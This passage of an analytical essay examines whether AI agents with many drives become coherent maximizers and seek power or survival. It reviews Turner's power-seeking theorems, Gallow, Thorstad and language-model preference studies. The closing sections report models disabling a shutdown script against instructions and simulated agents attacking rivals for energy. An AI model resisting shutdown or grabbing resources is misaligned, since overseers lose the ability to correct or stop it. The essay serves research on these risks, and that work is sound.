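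Grace also leaves open whether an agent with truly incoherent preferences should want to reform. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A regards every trade in the circle as an improvement. It has a reason to stop only if it cares more about the total loss than about the individual gains.

Humans can reflect on their own choices, and many still violate the independence axiom in Allais's lottery problem. Grace takes this as a sign that the pressure toward coherence is not very strong. But she notes that computers have quickly done things that took humans hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, so the human case is weak evidence about AI.

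### Reform by makers and by training

An agent's makers can change it even if the agent sees nothing wrong. In another of Grace's examples, you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The AI may be coherent, if it values red balls more on Tuesdays. But you and the AI together have wasted money, so you have a reason to change the AI.

Makers will turn a drive-based agent into a utility maximizer only if they notice the loss from its incoherent choices, bear enough of that loss to care, and know how to fix the problem. They may also choose a different fix. When Bryson's simulated animal kept dying, she changed its thresholds and added rules, and it did well without a common currency for comparing drives. Makers may even want to protect some incoherence from correction, as Thornley does when he proposes a preferential gap between shutting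 down and continuing to run.

*Agency and Coherence* quotes an argument by Yudkowsky that an agent's habits could come to approximate a utility function that the agent doesn't contain. His example is an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. Training that penalizes the lost apple will make these separate habits fit together better, even if no one notices the waste. Yudkowsky compares this to arithmetic, where a person can take many correct steps and arrive at a true statement about numbers, although nothing in the brain checks each step against all the numbers.

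This argument applies only to losses that affect the training score. If every training episode ended on Monday evening, the agent would give up five apples and never experience what happened on Tuesday. Similarly, a drive-based agent whose hunger and thirst never conflict during training could learn to satisfy each one very well and still have no sensible way to choose between them when they conflict later.

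### Competition with coherent rivals

*Agency and Coherence* also describes a population of simple self-copying agents with random reflexes. Some of them turn situation A into B, B into C, and C back into A. Coherent agents never go in such cycles, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. Once coherent agents are common, the selection pressure for coherence increases, because they can look for incoherent agents and take their resources. Most machine learning systems train alone, so they face only the weaker pressure that exists without such competitors.

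To exploit an agent's inconsistency, a rival has to find it, profit from it, and keep the agent trading. A trader can't lead an agent that has vetoes through a circle of trades, and the agent that traded meal and drink vouchers all day could protect itself by planning for the evening. Agents with strict priorities are also safe from most money pumps. The agents at greatest risk have circular preferences and no way to refuse an offer.

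Coherence can also be too expensive. One reader of *Agency and Coherence* compared a coherent agent that takes 1 unit of time per step with a sloppier one that takes 0.99 but makes an incoherent move on 1% of steps. If a single bad move loses the race, the sloppy agent finishes *n* steps without one with probability

0.99ⁿ.

The sloppy agent wins most races of up to 68 steps and loses most longer ones, assuming that no rival exploits its bad moves. An animal that has to decide within a second whether to run might gain little from greater consistency, while an agent carrying out a plan with thousands of steps could gain a lot.

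A drive-based agent might build a utility maximizer without becoming one. A reply to DragonGod's *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023) points out that agents with changeable values could do this while leaving themselves unaltered. DragonGod, a pseudonymous writer, responded that nobody knows how to design a capable maximizer directly, because capable systems come from search processes such as training. The reply was that one can always wrap an existing mind in a loop that generates plans, scores them, and picks the best, however inefficient this may be at first. That seems right in principle. If so, proving that drive-based agents stay as they are would not rule out the existence of maximizers.

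### Drives that learn not to get in each other's way

DragonGod's essay argues that global utility maximization may be an unnatural form for intelligent systems. It draws on *shard theory*, an account of values by the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. They describe a value as a *shard*, an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts and that reinforcement strengthens or weakens. A person might have one shard that responds to dogs and another that responds to diamonds, without having a fixed function that ranks all possible histories of the universe by their dogs and diamonds.

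DragonGod quotes Turner's suggestion that utility is a useful "measuring stick" in some situations. A person can use it to make a sensible plan that doesn't waste money they could spend on dogs or diamonds, and then stop using it.

In this view, an agent becomes more coherent as its shards stop undermining each other. Suppose a hungry mouse sets out for a distant field, but turns back halfway out of fear whenever the cat is awake. After enough wasted trips, it learns not to set out then. Its hunger and fear no longer work against each other, though it still has no general exchange rate between food and danger.

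DragonGod's main evidence comes from evolution. Fear, play and friendship probably evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, yet mammals seem to value them for their own sake. Selection for a single quantity, reproductive success, thus produced many drives instead of one desire to reproduce. This is good evidence that an optimizing process need not produce an agent that optimizes the same thing, but weaker evidence about an agent that can inspect and rewrite its own values, which no nonhuman mammal can do.

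DragonGod also asks whether one would take a pill that made one a maximizer of a simple utility function. Someone who cares about many things has reason to refuse, because a simple function would leave most of them out. But Omohundro's rewrite doesn't require a simple function. A pill that kept all of one's current values and only made the trade-offs between them consistent would be harder to refuse.

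An agent can still lose out by trading off its drives differently in separate contexts. Suppose the mouse accepts an extra percentage point of risk for four seeds in the yard, but refuses the same risk for five seeds at the pond. It would get one more seed at the same total risk by doing the reverse. Learning in each place separately wouldn't correct this, because hunger and fear never interfere with each other in either place. If the mouse cares where it eats, there may be nothing to correct, just as Grace sees no internal pressure on an agent that values red balls more on Tuesdays.

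Shard theory seems more accurate for agents that learn one situation at a time. Omohundro's argument is stronger for an agent that plans across situations, because that agent could notice the missing seed.

### Whether coherence is well defined for real agents

All this assumes that we can tell whether an agent's preferences conflict. Shah had shown that any behavior fits some utility function, so Grace looks inside the agent instead. She imagines two parked cars. The couple in the first are happy to sit there together. In the second, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give in. Neither car is moving, but only the second couple have a reason to change.

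Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that this doesn't explain what counts as a preference inside a real agent. Grace's closest attempt at a definition refers to a tendency to produce certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, which again describes behavior. Ngo compared utility to the health points of a video game character. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people die if they suffer enough damage, but this doesn't make health points a well-defined property of a person.

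Daniel Kokotajlo replied that health points would be very useful if they helped doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed, but said they would be a poor guide to designing an artificial liver, because nothing in a liver's cells or chemistry corresponds to them. He thinks people make a similar mistake when they use utilities to reason about how to build an AI.

A mouse choosing between food and water may be more thirsty than hungry while its neural activity is still in the state that leads it to choose food. We could say that it prefers water and is making a mistake, or that it prefers food until its neural state changes. Only the first description implies an inconsistency to remove. Ngo's objection doesn't remove the pressure to avoid waste, since the mouse can die of thirst under either description, but it does make it unclear what a fully coherent version of the mouse would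 prefer.

### Consistent answers from language models

Researchers have looked for coherent preferences in language models. These models don't have separate drives like hunger and thirst, so the results are mainly evidence about whether training makes preferences more coherent.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, measured stated preferences. They compiled 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility with some random variation to each outcome. In their model, the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

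Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much it varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both σ's are 0.5, the language model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. The chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle fell below 1% in the largest models, compared with 25% for random choices. Larger models also assigned a gamble a utility closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

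One result points away from a consistent maximizer. When Mazeika and colleagues asked about money now or later, *hyperbolic* discounting described larger models' answers better than it did smaller ones'. Suppose an agent values a sum at

amount / (1 + 0.5 × months of delay).

This agent prefers $1,200 in 13 months (worth 160) to $1,000 in 12 months (worth 143). A year later, without having learned anything new, it prefers $1,000 now to $1,200 in a month (worth 800). The agent that always planned to work tomorrow changed its mind in the same way.

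These answers, including the ones about paintings, are all responses to hypothetical questions. The standard question also asks which state of the world the model would prefer without specifying whether choosing one outcome prevents the other. Consistent answers could therefore reflect a stable judgment about which outcome would be better news, without any tendency to bring that outcome about.

### Choices with consequences

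*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) had each of 20 models choose between questions 900 times, and each time the model had to answer the question it picked. More capable models had fewer cycles in their choices, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the probability of a cycle.

Some of this trend comes from *position bias*, a tendency to pick an option because it is listed first or second. If the experimenters shuffle the order, a model that always takes the first option in effect chooses tasks at random, so its choices often form cycles. Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and a second, rank-based test was no longer statistically significant. In a similar experiment with tasks from various occupations, the correlation fell to −0.25 after this correction and could easily have been due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer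 the uncorrected figures because cyclic choices are incoherent whatever causes them. That is fair, but overcoming position bias is different from resolving a conflict between things one wants.

Researchers can also infer a model's preferences from its decisions under uncertainty. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models medical cases and asked for the probability that the patient was ill. They separately asked the models to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then estimated how bad each model seemed to consider each kind of error. Suppose a missed illness has a loss of 5, a false alarm 1 and deferring 0.5. At a 20% chance of illness, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1, so the model should defer.

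Yamin and colleagues found that the models' decisions were substantially but not perfectly consistent. All the models struggled to describe the error weights that best explained their decisions, or to use different weights when asked. The study measured decisions, though only on written cases. It suggests that a model can trade off two kinds of error fairly consistently without being able to describe the trade-off accurately, much like the hospital administrator who had never put a price on a life.

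In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether stated preferences motivate a model to work harder. They first repeated the earlier kind of experiment with seven models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. For each task, they told the model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. Three other language models judged the work without knowing the promised outcome.

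| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference for any model on any task. Pleas for effort did improve the work, which shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect it. According to *Do LLMs have desires*, a summary of the same study, even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. One reader suggested that the models could tell the scenario was fake. The researchers replied that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did affect the work. This makes the reader's explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

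The language models ranked hundreds of outcomes consistently but didn't work harder for the ones they ranked highest. Their rankings thus lack the motivating effect of even a simple drive such as hunger, which makes a mouse search for food whether or not the mouse could rank food against everything else.

Other kinds of self-report may match models' choices better. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares how motivated models say they are to do a task with their choices, effort and performance. A reader of *Do LLMs have desires* cited it as evidence that such reports match choices. The reply was that a model's stated enthusiasm for a task may simply predict how well it will do. Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only the promised outcome, which tests more directly whether a model pursues outcomes.

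### Inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the consistency of models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They split a model's error into *bias*, which is how far its average answer is from the correct one, and *variance*, which is how much its answers differ when it repeats the task:

error = bias² + variance.

They call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. Here are three made-up models answering a question whose correct answer is 10:

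| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 9 or 15, equally often | 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 9 or 11, equally often | 0 | 1 | 100% |

The last model is the most accurate and also the most incoherent by this measure.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. In one model family, larger models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced variance, but an agent acting in the world often can't undo an action and try again.

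Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper concludes that advanced AI is more likely to fail unpredictably than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that this conclusion confuses a technical definition of incoherence with the ordinary one. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* adds that the experiments are compatible with explanations unrelated to the models.

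The study's definition of coherence, which is based on variance, also differs from the one used in coherence arguments. An agent that always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no variance in its choices, even though a trader could exploit it. Variance can also be harmless, as when a utility maximizer picks randomly between two equally good paths. The study therefore can't show whether a model's preferences fit a utility function.

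In an experiment closer to the question of whether training produces an optimizer, Hägele and colleagues trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models ended up closer to that point. But as model size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, meaning the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to keep moving there reliably.

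## Whether agents with many drives still seek resources and survival

A mouse's drives to eat, drink and sleep compete over almost everything, but staying alive serves all of them. If having a need common to all its drives is enough to make an agent protect itself and collect resources, it matters less whether the agent maximizes a utility function now or would come to do so later.

### From useful to pursued

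Bostrom's argument for instrumental convergence starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, the claim that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the examples of calculating digits of π and reshaping the Earth into a tetrahedron. Whatever the goal is, the agent is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps the goal, and gains knowledge and resources. An agent that reasons well about how to achieve its goal will notice this and act on it. We could therefore predict some of its behavior without knowing its goals. People might get in the agent's way, since they can switch it off and use resources it could use.

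In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that most of these means are kinds of power. An agent must survive to have any ability to pursue its goals, and resources and knowledge increase that ability.

Gallow distinguishes the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it would be rational to pursue, while Bostrom treats them as one. A billion dollars would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

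*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) draws the same distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals. Thorstad's example is that money would help him in many ways, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and the welfare of others.

Whether several drives restrain an agent like this depends on its arbitration rule. Suppose robbing a bank is worth 10 to a drive for wealth and −8 to a concern for other people. An agent that adds these values robs the bank, since the total is 2. A winner-take-all agent robs it whenever the drive for wealth is strongest. An agent with mutual veto never robs it. Thorstad's point also requires a drive that opposes the robbery, and hunger, thirst and fear of predators wouldn't oppose it.

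Even an agent that pursues power may want only a little. Most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world. Thorstad argues that a prediction of catastrophe needs the much stronger premise that many kinds of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a country can seek power without destroying all its rivals, partly because it may care somewhat about the people who live in them.

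### Three outcomes against one

Alex Turner, one of the two researchers behind shard theory, had earlier tried to state the argument mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which choices would be best for most of the goals an agent could have.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork. The left branch leads to permanent shutdown. The right branch leads to a hub, from which the robot can go to a field, a pond or a shed and stay there. The robot is a winner-take-all agent that plans ahead, so it heads for the outcome its strongest drive ranks first. If that drive is equally likely to favor any of the four outcomes, the robot has a three in four chance of going right, so it usually avoids shutdown even though it has no drive to survive.

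The tendency doesn't require perfect planning. If the robot picks a branch at random 10% of the time, it still avoids shutdown with probability

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.725.

Suppose instead that a robot reacts only to present cues. It follows whichever branch smells more like what its strongest drive is for, and the smell at the fork carries no information about what lies beyond. If the smell is equally likely to favor either branch, the robot goes right half the time. With 99 outcomes beyond the hub, the planner would avoid shutdown 99% of the time, but the reactive robot would still go right only half the time.

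Turner and colleagues study agents that maximize reward in a world with finitely many states. They define the *power* of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from that state. If each outcome's reward is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent cares only about the long run, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. From the hub, the agent can choose the best of three outcomes, so the hub's power is the average of the highest of three such numbers, which is 3/4.

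The main proof swaps rewards, so it doesn't depend on this way of drawing them. If a reward function makes shutdown the single best outcome, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the field makes the field best. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of the pond or the shed likewise makes that outcome best. Each reward function that favors shutdown therefore has three rearrangements that favor the hub. Turner and colleagues proved a general version, in which at least as many rearrangements favor the larger set of outcomes as the smaller one. As a result, agents that maximize their long-run average reward tend to avoid states they can never leave, such as shutdown or the "game over" screen in *Pac-Man*.

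More power doesn't always make a choice better. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which one route leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The first route is best for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

The 75% in the robot example is a share of possible drives, not the probability that a real robot will avoid shutdown, because engineers don't choose drives at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also caution that trained agents are rarely optimal and often can't observe their whole environment.

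### Agents that don't maximize

Most of the agents in earlier examples don't maximize anything as neat as a reward function. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that the tendency to seek power doesn't depend on maximizing. An agent only has to be *retargetable*, meaning roughly that rearranging its settings can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

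The example is a simplified *Pac-Man* with three outcomes: dying, eating a cherry and eating an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. The table shows, for each decision rule, how many of the six assignments make it more likely to choose survival (either fruit) than death, and how many do the reverse.

| Decision rule | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Equally likely |
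|---|---|---|---|
| Take the highest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Take the lowest utility | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random, strongly favoring higher utilities | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Even an agent that tries to do as badly as possible usually stays alive when it survives in two of the three possible outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli also proved that if one set of outcomes contains *n* copies of a smaller set, the tendency to choose from the larger set is at least *n* times as strong.

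The same reasoning applies to many rules for combining drives. Suppose a robot at the fork has several drives, and each drive is equally likely to rank the four outcomes in any order. If the robot adds up its drives' values, or minimizes the worst loss to any drive, it treats shutdown like any other outcome. So, ties aside, it also avoids shutdown in three cases out of four.

Mutual veto is an exception because it favors whatever will happen by default. The robot acts only if some other outcome is better for every drive. If it will shut down by default, and the drives' rankings are random and independent, such an outcome exists in 23 of 48 cases (about 48%) with two drives and in about 28% with three. If the robot will end up in the field by default, the same vetoes usually keep it running. With two drives, shutdown is better than the field for both only a quarter of the time. Adding drives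 therefore makes the robot less likely to act, whether to prevent shutdown or to cause it.

Reactive agents don't tend to seek resources or survival, because their settings apply to actions rather than outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a character starts at the top of a ladder and has five possible actions. If every action except climbing down is fatal, an agent with random preferences over actions picks a fatal one four times out of five. An agent that can plan and has random preferences over where it ends up will usually climb down, because most of the places it could end up are beyond the ladder. A mouse with arbitrary reflexes would therefore have no tendency to survive, and might well tend to die.

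Turner and Tadepalli consider agents of the first kind less worrying but also less useful. They expect better training methods to produce agents that people can redirect toward more kinds of outcomes. DQN, an older learning algorithm, never got out of the first room of the game, so changing its rewards could not make it leave. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can learn to fetch a sword there if the sword is worth more than the key in the first room. Being easier to redirect makes an agent useful for more tasks, but it also makes the agent tend to keep its options open.

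### Gallow's random desires

Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random, but reaches a more skeptical conclusion. If we compare just two plans, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one, even if one brings much more food or safety. In the robot example, the robot prefers shutdown to the pond half the time. The hub has an advantage only because the robot can choose among three outcomes once it gets there. If a random draw decided where the robot went from the hub, it would prefer the hub to shutdown only half the time.

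Gallow did find three biases. First, the agent tends to leave less up to chance. Suppose it can choose either of two certain outcomes or a gamble with equal chances of three others. If the strength of its desire for each outcome is drawn from the same bell curve, it takes the gamble about 29% of the time and each certain outcome about 35% of the time. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources or improving one's own mind usually leaves less to chance.

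Second, the agent tends to choose actions that allow more choices later, as the robot does at the fork. This tendency can lead it to risk its life. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will tend to play. In replies to readers, Gallow noted that the first two biases can conflict. There may be more plans that begin by gaining power, but such plans also tend to be less predictable.

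The third bias is toward keeping one's desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change them so that it will choose *a*. If it cares about how it gets there as well as what it gets, two of the three possible results involve keeping its desires, so an agent with random desires keeps them two times out of three. A planner controlled by hunger might have a similar reason to stop thirst from taking over. However, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

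Gallow's results assume that we know nothing about what the agent wants. Cappelen and colleagues mention this limitation and regard the force of convergence arguments as unsettled. Gallow's assumption doesn't hold for an agent that feels hunger, thirst and fear, since we know roughly what each drive is for.

### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad objects that a count of outcomes is too easy to reverse. Suppose the designers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The robot can move among these states but never leave the network. If Dreamland had ten states and the robot's strongest drive were equally likely to favor any of these or any of the three places beyond the hub, the robot would go to Dreamland 10 times out of 13. If that prediction is right, adding harmless states is an easy safety measure. But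 if a sensible agent would treat all the dream states as much the same, counting states was never a good way to predict its behavior.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about a real agent by rearranging its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers produces a person who prefers to rob her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list allows many more rearrangements that favor crime. These possible rearrangements don't make Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, if training has reliably given a robot a drive to shut down on request, building more rooms beyond the hub won't make it disobey.

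The number of outcomes beyond the hub does matter if training sometimes fails, because it affects how often a failure leads the robot to avoid shutdown. Suppose the robot acquires the intended drive 90% of the time and an arbitrary one otherwise. It then avoids shutdown with probability 0.1 × 0.75 = 7.5%. With 99 outcomes beyond the hub, the probability rises to 9.9%, but it can never exceed the 10% failure rate, which depends on how the designers train the robot.

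Thorstad expects that rate to be low for capable systems that have learned a great deal about human morality. He asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This shows that the model could recognize a terrible plan, but not that a future agent would reject a less obviously bad one in the middle of a long task.

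Tarsney's paper is a partial reply to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's case, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Tarsney defines power in a more general setting and proves that it is a convergent goal in several senses, but also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether a workshop or a library gives an agent more power depends on whether it wants to build things or to learn.

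The prediction is more useful for agents that might gain absolute or nearly absolute power. In the robot example, if the robot could also shut itself down from the hub, going right would give it access to all four outcomes. Apart from the delay, going right would then be at least as good for every possible drive, so no count would be necessary.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, but doubts the coherence arguments that every capable agent must do so. The results are therefore most relevant to an agent with many drives when it plans ahead and compares whole outcomes.

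### Full stomachs and full larders

In the robot example, each drive favored one place. Hunger is different because eating weakens it. A mouse whose hunger responds only to a sensed deficit stops looking for food when it reaches its set point, even if there is plenty of seed nearby. Drives like this seem to put a natural limit on the search for resources.

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In the case of hunger, if the mouse's goal is to remove its present deficit, more seed doesn't promote that goal once the mouse is full. If the goal is to be well fed in the future, and anything that makes this more likely promotes it, then more seed is always useful.

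Suppose a mouse needs one meal a day, and each day has a 10% chance of being the last day of winter. If it stores *n* meals, its chance of running out is 0.9ⁿ:

| Meals stored | Chance of running out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

A mouse's hunger can have a set point without limiting how much food the mouse stores. If storing food has no downside, a mouse that maximizes its probability of staying fed will keep storing it forever, because its chance of going hungry never reaches zero.

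A second danger can limit how much food the mouse stores. If each meal requires a trip with a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, the mouse should stop at 44 meals, because the next trip would add more risk than it removes. If the mouse could cut that chance to one in ten thousand by driving away the neighborhood cats, it should do so and then store 66 meals. A mouse that wants only to stay fed and alive would therefore come to want more food and more control over its surroundings.

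A designer might instead tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of staying fed. Ignoring the danger of the trips, storing 44 meals would meet this standard, and so would storing 4,000. An agent that picks at random among acceptable plans could still store far too much, which is why satisficing rules also show a tendency in Turner and Tadepalli's table. To prevent this, the designer would have to add a preference for smaller stores or another drive that pushes against large ones.

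Satiation therefore reliably limits resource-seeking only in agents that don't look ahead. The homeostatic agents that learned to warm themselves before a chill already look ahead a little, though they discount distant rewards steeply, which would limit how much they saved.

### Why animals hoard

Many animals, including the gray jays in the raisin experiment, store food they don't need at the moment. A Clark's nutcracker, a mountain bird of western North America, hides tens of thousands of pine seeds each autumn, usually more than it will eat. Neither bird would store food if present hunger were the only drive involved.

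An agent can seek resources without planning to. The ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels by hand, without nuts or soil. When he later gave them nuts, they went through the motions of burying them, even on a bare floor. The squirrels had never experienced a winter, so they could hardly have been planning for one. They had a drive to bury nuts, which evolved by natural selection because burying nuts helped their ancestors survive winter.

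Hoarding can also have something like a set point of its own. In 1980, Marc Fantino and Michel Cabanac found that rats began to hoard when their body weight fell below a certain level, and hoarded more the further it fell. A rat in good condition left extra food where it was, unlike the mouse that always wants a larger store.

Some birds seem to prepare for a need they don't yet have. In an experiment that Caroline Raby and colleagues published in 2007, scrub jays learned that they would get no breakfast if they woke in one room. When given food in the evening, they hid more of it in that room than in another where they always got breakfast. The jays have ordinary drives and provided for a future deficit, but the experiment covered only one night.

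The essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues from the values of mammals that researchers should rethink instrumental convergence. Just as fear became a drive in its own right in mammals, other useful means may become drives in AI systems, though not in the form Bostrom and Omohundro expected.

This supports part of the original prediction, since it is another way for agents with very different lives to end up protecting themselves. But these drives are narrow. A mouse fears the smell of cats but may still eat poison that tastes like food. It has no general wish to survive, so it would not defend an off switch unless something about the switch frightened it. A planner, by contrast, can recognize a new threat if it understands that the threat would stop it from getting what it wants.

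Training could produce narrow drives in AI as well. If a robot earns no more reward after falling down the stairs, it may learn to avoid stairs without any concept of its own survival. If its training episodes also ended early whenever someone pressed a red button, it could learn to keep people away from red buttons. Satiation would not limit this habit, because the robot has no set point for red buttons.

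### Tests on language models

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested whether language models can manage needs that have a limit, using simple text-based simulations. In some, a model had to keep one or more quantities near a target, where too much was as bad as too little. In others, it had to divide its effort between goals with diminishing returns.

The models often understood the task and did well at first. In longer runs, especially those with more than one objective, some began to increase a single quantity without limit and neglect the others, and they rarely recovered. This resembles the failure that critics of simple maximizers worry about, although nobody had trained these models to maximize those quantities.

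The models may have continued a pattern they had started, since a language model processes the record of its earlier actions before choosing the next one. The result therefore doesn't show that they wanted more of anything. But the cause matters little to someone who relies on a model to stop when it has enough. Describing a set point in the instructions is evidently a weaker control than hunger that fades as an animal eats.

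In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) looked for self-preservation by placing models in a simulated world where agents needed energy to stay alive. Some models attacked other agents when food became very scarce. When told to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly area, many agents abandoned the task. The instructions hadn't told them to survive. However, the text that such models learn from includes many stories and games in which characters avoid death, so the agents may have been imitating those characters.

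In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) had models work through a series of simple math problems on a computer. Partway through, the models learned that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Some disabled the shutdown script, in certain cases despite an instruction to allow the shutdown. How often this happened varied greatly with the model and the wording of the instructions.

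Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction mattered more. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the models they tested complied. This suggests that those models were trying to complete the task rather than preserve themselves. Their behavior still fits the convergence argument, which requires only that shutdown interfere with some other goal. It also shows that a clear instruction can sometimes outweigh that goal.

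Language models wrote no better essays when the prize was an outcome they ranked highly, which is a reason to interpret all of these tests cautiously. A model in the middle of a task may remove an obstacle without having any preference about the wider world. To test whether drives like hunger make an agent seek resources and resist shutdown, researchers would have to build agents that differ only in their drives, their arbitration rule and how far ahead they plan, and give each the same chance to stockpile food or block the off switch.
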